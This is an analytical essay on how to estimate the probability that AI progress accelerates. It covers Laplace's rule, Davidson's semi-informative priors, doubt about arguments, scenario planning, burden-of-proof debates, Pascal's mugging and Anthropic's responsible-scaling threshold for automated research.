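Even the length of the time unit affects the result. For the first ten years of a new field, Laplace's rule gives a 91 percent chance of success if a trial lasts a year, 83 percent if it lasts two years and 99 percent if it lasts a month. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects this. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m*), whatever the unit. For AGI, after 70 years without success, the chance in the next ten is 10/80, or 12.5 percent. The same formula is behind Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander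 used to estimate the wait for another breakthrough like the transformer. The correction removes the arbitrary choice between months and years, but forecasters still face the much more important choice of whether to measure trials in years or in amount of research.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The other problem with Laplace's rule is its starting point. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that the rule tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events because it gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success. Somebody who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year, whereas Herbert Simon's optimistic forecast was twenty years.

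The starting point also matters when there are only a few trials. Epoch AI's data from December 2021 to December 2025 contain one lasting acceleration. If we count this period as four yearly trials with one success, Laplace's rule gives a 33 percent chance of another acceleration in the following year. The rule would have given 17 percent even if there had been no acceleration in those four years.

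Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, chosen by looking at comparable projects. With Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2, and it gives a 12 percent chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026. If *N* is 300, the chance is 10/379, or 2.6 percent.

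The result now depends on *N*, which Davidson tried to narrow down using several reference classes, meaning sets of past cases that resemble the new one. One consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successful research efforts of this kind, with a median completion time of 75 years, and then allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. Another consists of the very rare technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for *N*, with a central value of 300, but called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

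When the starting probability is this low, decades of failure have little effect on it. Seventy failed years reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. People who think AGI is very unlikely in the coming decades therefore cannot base that view mainly on its absence so far. In this framework, they must have believed before the research began that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

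Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when each trial was a year, 8 percent when it was a percentage increase in research, and 15 percent when it was a percentage increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. A weighted average, which included an initial 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, was 8 percent. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

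These estimates deliberately leave out what AI can do. Davidson compares the forecaster to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on how much research and computing had been done and whether AGI had arrived. In 2021 Davidson thought the omission made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. Now that AI can finish long software projects and prove famous theorems, leaving it out probably makes the figures too low.

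One of Davidson's reference classes has since shown how a historical rate can fail. AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.3 of 100 problems in six months. In the six months before December 2026, people and AI solved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems. The two sets of problems are not the same, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold difference, and the old rate came from a time when only people were looking for proofs.

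### Doubt about the argument itself

Very low probabilities usually come from an argument rather than from counting cases, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include this possibility by writing the probability of an event *X* as

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where *A* means that the argument is sound, and P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of the event if it is. Suppose an argument puts the chance of an acceleration at one in a million. There is a 1 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of an acceleration is 10 percent. Then

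P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The total is about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it would hardly change if the argument's estimate were one in a billion.

The same applies to a proof that something is impossible, because the proof makes only the first term zero. A reader who in 2024 thought there was a 5 percent chance of an error in van Rooij and colleagues' proof could not justifiably put the probability of human-like AI at zero. Guerzhoy found an error in the proof that same year.

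Ord and colleagues use records of past mistakes to estimate how often arguments fail. One analysis suggests that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Since many mistakes never lead to a retraction, the true rate of serious error is probably higher. Long arguments are especially prone to error. A safety analysis for one particle collider needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole analysis a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. A 1 percent chance of a flaw is therefore a modest estimate for an argument about the future of AI, which has far less tested theory behind it than particle physics.

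The 10 percent, the chance of an acceleration if the argument fails, is much harder to justify. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the most difficult to estimate. A flaw does not necessarily make the event likely, because some flaws change the answer only slightly. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, two to four times their estimate, because they had neglected what one form of lithium would do in the explosion. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, 20 to 40 million years, was too low by a factor of more than a hundred, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

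A sensible fallback is the probability that seemed right before anyone made the argument. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery. Someone calculates that Bob has a tiny chance of winning, but they may have misunderstood how the draw works, or the lottery may even be fixed. Bob's chance is still tiny, because there is no more reason to think the lottery is fixed in his favour than in anyone else's.

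The fallback probability for a doubling in the pace of AI progress is much higher than for a winning lottery ticket. Even a 1 percent chance each year gives almost 10 percent over a decade, and the pace has already risen once since 2021. Ten percent is therefore defensible, and perhaps low. It would be far too high for a thousandfold acceleration, which has no historical precedent.

It can also help to run the calculation backwards. If the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the total probability of an acceleration stays below one in 100,000 only if the probability of an acceleration given a flawed argument is below one in 1,000. Anyone who claims that the total is below one in 100,000 has to defend the one-in-1,000 figure as well as the argument.

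A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt if it would fail for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Skeptics of AI don't always have independent arguments. The intractability arguments generally depend on P ≠ NP or something close to it, so one discovery could invalidate them all.

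Doubt about an argument also lowers very high probabilities. Suppose an argument makes an acceleration 99.9 percent certain, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the probability of an acceleration is 30 percent. The overall probability is then about 93 percent. Estimates in the middle range, such as Erdil's 10 to 20 percent for a software-only singularity, usually change very little. So this method counts mainly against estimates near 0 or 100 percent, including the view that the singularity is inevitable.

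### The catch-all hypothesis

Someone who forecasts an acceleration by listing its possible causes has to allow for causes missing from the list. The usual way is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which amounts to "none of the above". If the listed possibilities exclude one another and have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, then

P(catch-all) = 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ)

For example, a forecaster asked what the main source of AI progress will be in 2035 might give 45 percent to larger versions of present models, 20 percent to continual learning and 15 percent to better data, which leaves 20 percent for everything else. But subtraction doesn't justify a remainder of 20 percent rather than 2 or 60.

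Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to give an unforeseen breakthrough a probability. Probability theory normally starts from a complete set of possibilities, whose probabilities add up to 1. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* studies how people should reason when they lack such a set. In one example, a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy a flat considers whether the landlord will raise the rent, and only later realizes that the landlord might sell. Steele and Stefánsson call this awareness growth by expansion, because the new possibility is inconsistent with all the old ones. They call it refinement when the tenant divides a familiar possibility into more detailed ones.

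They object to a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be. Defining it would require starting with all possibilities and subtracting the ones on the list, but nobody can survey all possibilities, and the idea of a complete set may not be coherent. They accept a more modest catch-all, which covers whatever a person suspects they have left out. In their view, it differs only in degree from the vague events that people reason about every day. For example, a commuter can allow for an unusual incident on the road without specifying whether it will be a collision or an attack by magpies.

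This also avoids MacIntyre's puzzle about the wheel, because the Stone Age forecaster could have given a probability to somebody finding an easier way to move heavy loads.

Steele and Stefánsson apply the idea to spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A policy-maker might favour spraying under every outcome anyone has described and still reject it because the unknown side effects seem too dangerous. This choice is consistent if the catch-all is probable enough and bad enough. In principle, an observer could infer from such choices how bad the policy-maker expects the unknown outcomes to be.

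According to *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, people overlook possibilities because their capacity to think is limited, so ordinary precise probabilities are well suited to describing their unawareness. This account fits J. W. Campbell's mistake about the Moon rocket, which more thought could have corrected, but not Auguste Comte's mistake about the stars, which took new experiments to correct.

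We could estimate the probability from past forecasts. Suppose forecasters had listed the likely sources of progress before each of 20 past periods, and the main source was missing from every list in three of those periods. Laplace's rule would then give the catch-all a probability of 4/22, or about 18 percent, for the next period. The studies of old forecasts do not provide such a count.

Forecasts of named breakthroughs are much easier to check. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* listed a 17 percent chance of a major breakthrough in continual learning by December, and a 23 percent chance that Anthropic would solve a Millennium problem in mathematics by then. The second happened in November, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One result is weak evidence about whether 23 percent was a good estimate, but with a hundred such forecasts, someone could check whether the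 probabilities matched how often the events happened.

Forecasters can easily make a catch-all probability too large. Something that nobody has predicted will almost certainly happen in AI during the next ten years, but it may not affect the pace of progress. The catch-all should be the probability of an unforeseen event that doubles the pace. Adding it to a hazard rate based on past breakthroughs also counts surprises twice, because many of those breakthroughs were unforeseen.

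### New paradigms in timeline models

Two of the best-known models of when advanced AI will arrive contain no separate term for an unforeseen breakthrough. The older one, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model from 2020, forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. It got that name because it uses biology to estimate how much computation such AI would need.

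The evolution anchor requires the most computation. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution performed about 10⁴¹ operations, while Davidson estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Cotra combined estimates of the computation required with forecasts of how quickly algorithms would improve and how much computation developers could afford. The median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project.

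In a model like this, a breakthrough can appear only as a lower compute requirement or as faster algorithmic progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a discovery that cuts the requirement a thousandfold brings the date forward by three years. The huge range between the anchors allows for a lot of uncertainty about how AI will eventually work, but it treats the requirement as fixed and doesn't represent when somebody might find a better method.

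Davidson later used the same approach in a model that put AGI in 2040. Computation and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Such forecasts can therefore be wrong by a decade without any surprising new paradigm, because the familiar inputs grow faster than expected. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test such models as rigorously as they test climate models.

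The AI Futures Model of December 2025 starts instead from METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo wondered whether the group should represent new paradigms as a yearly percentage chance of changing the trend's slope, which would put a hazard rate inside a trend forecast. Since the model did not do this, the forecasters adjusted its results by hand. Lifland moved the median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. Kokotajlo kept the median but spread the probability more widely in both directions, which left about a 9 percent chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance of no AGI by 2050.

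### Surprises at both ends

Kokotajlo was right to widen both ends, because obstacles can be as unforeseen as breakthroughs. Physicists who tried to build fusion reactors in the 1950s found that hot plasma escaped their magnetic fields in unexpected ways. AI developers might likewise discover that a method stops working at larger scale, or lose access to chips for a reason nobody has considered.

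To see how much this matters, suppose the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by exactly 14 points a year unless something changes the pace, and that only the first change counts. The table shows the total gain after ten years.

| Possible surprises | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| A 4% chance per year that the pace doubles | 140 | 140 | 243 |
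| The same, plus a 4% chance per year that the pace halves | 90 | 140 | 241 |

The median is the same in every row, so readers who see only a forecaster's median cannot tell whether the forecaster took breakthroughs very seriously or ignored them. A forecaster who allows for breakthroughs but not for obstacles gets the middle row, in which surprises can only help progress.

The two rates don't have to be equal. Beyond 11 years, the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied tended to improve more slowly than forecast, which is a reason to give obstacles more weight. Over the next few years, though, METR's findings at Anthropic are a reason to give obstacles less weight.

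Surprises also affect dates unevenly. A milestone 70 points away takes five years to reach at the old pace. Doubling the pace brings the date forward by two and a half years, while halving it delays the date by five. Forecasts of dates should therefore extend further after the central estimate than before it. In December 2025 Lifland's 10th percentile for automated coding was mid-2027, only a year and a half away, so it could not have moved much earlier. Lifland's 90th percentile could move much later, and went from 2062 to 2085.

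## What to do about a possibility that cannot be excluded

Nobody can exclude either an acceleration of AI progress or a slowdown. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any" of them. A government could not act on every future it cannot exclude, because it could not both build power stations for a boom in data centres and hold off building them in case the boom ended.

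These futures differ greatly in how long a task AI can complete by mid-2030. In the fastest, each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes seven months, there are about 15 doublings in the 56 months from late 2025 to mid-2030, and the tasks become more than 30,000 times as long. If every doubling takes seven months, there are eight, and the tasks become 256 times as long. In a stall, task length hardly changes.

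Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the four futures. The experts they consulted mostly expected progress to slow or continue, though some also thought a stall or an acceleration was plausible. New evidence can still rule out a future. The stall in the paper begins after 2025, and the models of 2026 are already well beyond the 2025 level, though a stall could still begin next year.

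### One precaution at two probabilities

Suppose a government is considering a $200 million programme to test new AI models and respond to emergencies. The programme will prevent $10 billion of damage if the pace of progress doubles by the end of 2028, and will be useless otherwise.

| Chance of a doubling | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | +$800 million |
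| 2% | $200 million | 0 |
| 0.1% | $10 million | −$190 million |

The government cannot tell which row applies just from a proof that a doubling cannot be excluded. It doesn't need a precise probability, though. Different methods of estimating the probability can give quite different answers, but this matters here only if some are above 2 percent and others below.

The government can also choose a programme with other uses, which would be worthwhile at a lower probability of acceleration. If the same staff would prevent $150 million of damage from ordinary cyberattacks whatever the pace of progress, only $50 million of the cost remains to be justified by the possibility of acceleration. The programme is then worthwhile at any probability above 0.5 percent.

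### Who has to prove what

When people cannot agree on a probability, they often argue about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, put it on anyone who wants the state to restrict AI. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so advocates of restrictions must justify their risk estimates and answer the suspicion that these are too high. They leave aside most reasons why the estimates might be too low, because nobody is using low estimates to argue for restrictions.

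Others think the prospect of great harm reverses the burden of proof. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly recommends that, once AI can dramatically accelerate research, every leading developer should make "a strong argument" that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard unless its competitors do too.

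Reversing the burden of proof also requires an independent judge. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR's objections included the sample size and framing of a survey the report relied on.

Neither rule works well by itself, because both action and inaction can do great harm. Slower AI progress could delay medical treatments, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. It makes more sense for the burden of proof to rise with the cost of the measure. The $200 million programme is justified if the chance of a doubling is at least 2 percent, while a $5 billion ban that prevented the same damage would need a chance of at least 50 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard therefore suits the ban much better than it suits the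 programme.

Some people also argue about the burden of proof. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten thinks that since AI has advanced from simple chatbots to agents, skeptics should have to explain why progress would stop there. This is a reasonable defence of expecting progress to continue, but it doesn't support predicting an acceleration. Someone who predicts an acceleration also expects the trend to change and should explain why.

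### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI well enough for a government to rely on it. They consider three ways of justifying one:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI.
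- **Theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.
- **Judgment.** Without past cases or a theory, forecasters are guessing, and their guesses differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more.

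A good record on other questions does not show whose guess to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, the first would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of scoring better.

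That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to their scores. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough. Nobody has made that many scorable forecasts of rare events, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that data on deaths caused by present AI would provide little information about the future systems people fear.

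The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian probability, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. This misses their point, because they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object to governments basing costly policies on these particular probabilities.

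Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a better reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too, only in words. When they say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, a policymaker needs to know by how much. Hickman also describes Metaculus users' combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, which was 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. News headlines over the same weeks conflicted. But there have been many invasions, so this success does not answer the objection that extinction has no precedent.

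Numbers also make it possible to check whether someone's beliefs fit together. In another of Hickman's examples, a skeptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a certain huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 percent. After the attack happens, the skeptic raises the risk to one in a thousand. That is too big a change, because for any event *X* and evidence *E*,

P(*X* | *E*) ≤ P(*X*) / P(*E*)

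Here the limit is 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand. Nobody could have found this mistake if the skeptic had merely called both events "very unlikely".

In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepts this but adds that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. That is a fair correction, since a policy could pass their test and still be useless if the risk is high.

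Most of these objections do not apply to a forecast that AI progress will accelerate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting milestones such as test scores, because forecasters can build a track record on them. A doubling in the pace of progress is closer to a milestone than to extinction, because AI progress has sped up before and a forecast for 2028 can be scored within a few years. The objections do apply to an argument that faster progress would lead to catastrophe.

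### Small chances and large demands

In the comments on Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a skeptical reader complains that people who worry about AI are inconsistent about how likely disaster is. When challenged, they say that even a 10 or 25 percent chance is too high, but they behave as if disaster were nearly certain, by moving donations from starving children to AI research or by giving up art because AI will make it meaningless. The reader points out that a 25 percent chance of disaster leaves a 75 percent chance of a future in which art and feeding children still matter.

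Another reader answers that these are often different people. Some put the chance at 10 percent and others at 90, and a disagreement between people doesn't make any of them inconsistent. Someone who believes 90 percent may also argue for "at least 10 percent" because that is easier to defend and is enough to support the policy under discussion. The skeptic replies that this answer would excuse any movement whose members defend a modest claim and act on an extreme one.

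The answer clears individuals of inconsistency, but it does not justify any particular recommendation. To justify one, the advocate has to say what probability it requires. The programme in the example requires 2 percent. Abandoning a novel because AI will soon write better ones requires far more, at least for somebody who enjoys writing it. Skeptics also have to consider the required probability. Showing that the chance of disaster is 15 percent rather than 90 is not a reason to oppose a measure that is justified at 2 percent.

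### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by losses can give absurd results when the losses have no limit. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if the chance that God exists is tiny, because the reward is infinite. Yudkowsky gave this problem a modern form in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a short dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging".

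A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger asks how unlikely he thinks it is, then raises the promised reward until it outweighs the doubt. If Pascal gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance and the wallet holds $10, the mugger needs to offer just over $10 trillion worth of happiness. Anyone who decides by this arithmetic will hand over their wallet to whoever promises enough.

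Arguments about extinction can work the same way. If the loss includes every person who might ever live, even a one-in-a-billion chance outweighs all other concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reasoning strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

A chance of several percent can justify action even when the possible loss is not enormous. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that, to protect an ordinary sum of money. We can also use a forecaster's record to check whether probabilities of this size are about right, but no practical record would let us check a probability of one in a billion.

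The case for a precaution depends on the chance that it makes a difference, which may be much smaller than the chance of an acceleration. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an acceleration, a 5 percent chance that it then leads to a catastrophe, and a 1 percent chance that a certain law would prevent the catastrophe. The law then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of making a difference. It may still be worth passing, but an argument for it needs all three estimates, not just the 10 percent.

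### Planning without a single forecast

Governments often plan for several futures instead of only the most likely one. In June, the UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which contains five scenarios. AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two, and takes off in one. Officials are supposed to test a policy by asking how it would perform in each.

The two slow scenarios show that the harm from AI depends on more than the pace of progress. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but adoption is much wider, many people lose their jobs and security measures are less effective. Policies to address job losses or cyberattacks could therefore be worthwhile even if progress does not accelerate.

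Like the OECD's writers, the British officials gave no probabilities. This avoids false precision, but choosing scenarios still involves a judgment about what is likely. The first version of the study, in 2023, began with five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The researchers removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The slowest 2026 scenario is a slowdown, so a department that tests its plans only against this set will not test them against a stall. A reader may also assume that all the scenarios are equally likely, although nobody has claimed this.

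The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait, a danger may arrive before they are ready. The dilemma gets worse as progress speeds up, because AI capabilities change more in the time it takes to gather evidence. One response is to decide in advance which evidence will trigger which measures.

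### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

The best-known example of such a trigger is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which the company says it wrote to handle risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. One of its thresholds, for AI that automates research, is met if models could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

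Doubling the rate here means making two years of progress in one. If computation and better methods normally improve AI ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would improve it 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since progress may also depend on other things.

In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its latest model was below an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was becoming harder. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that on November 2 Anthropic warned, in documents for its stock-market listing, that it might be getting close. On November 10 the company said that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models rather than the speed it had observed so far.

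Two good reasons to act on an expectation are that better security takes time to build and that observed speed is hard to measure. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, so a rule that required an observed doubling would have left people arguing about whether it had happened. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check, especially when most of the evidence behind it is secret.

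Being unable to rule out a danger now has milder consequences for Anthropic than it once would have. Under its old policy, the company would have stopped training beyond a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped this pledge in February, partly because it saw little sense in pausing while competitors went ahead. It now plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, to work on much stronger security, and to publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

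Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to slow the pace at which AI improves, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes his September appeal. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed.

The threshold's definition does not specify how probable a doubling must be before Anthropic "expects" it. If the word means "more likely than not", the extra measures apply only above 50 percent. That may be sensible for the most demanding measures, but a precaution that takes little effort can be worthwhile at 2 percent. Anthropic's policy mentions that it may add earlier thresholds that would trigger less demanding measures.
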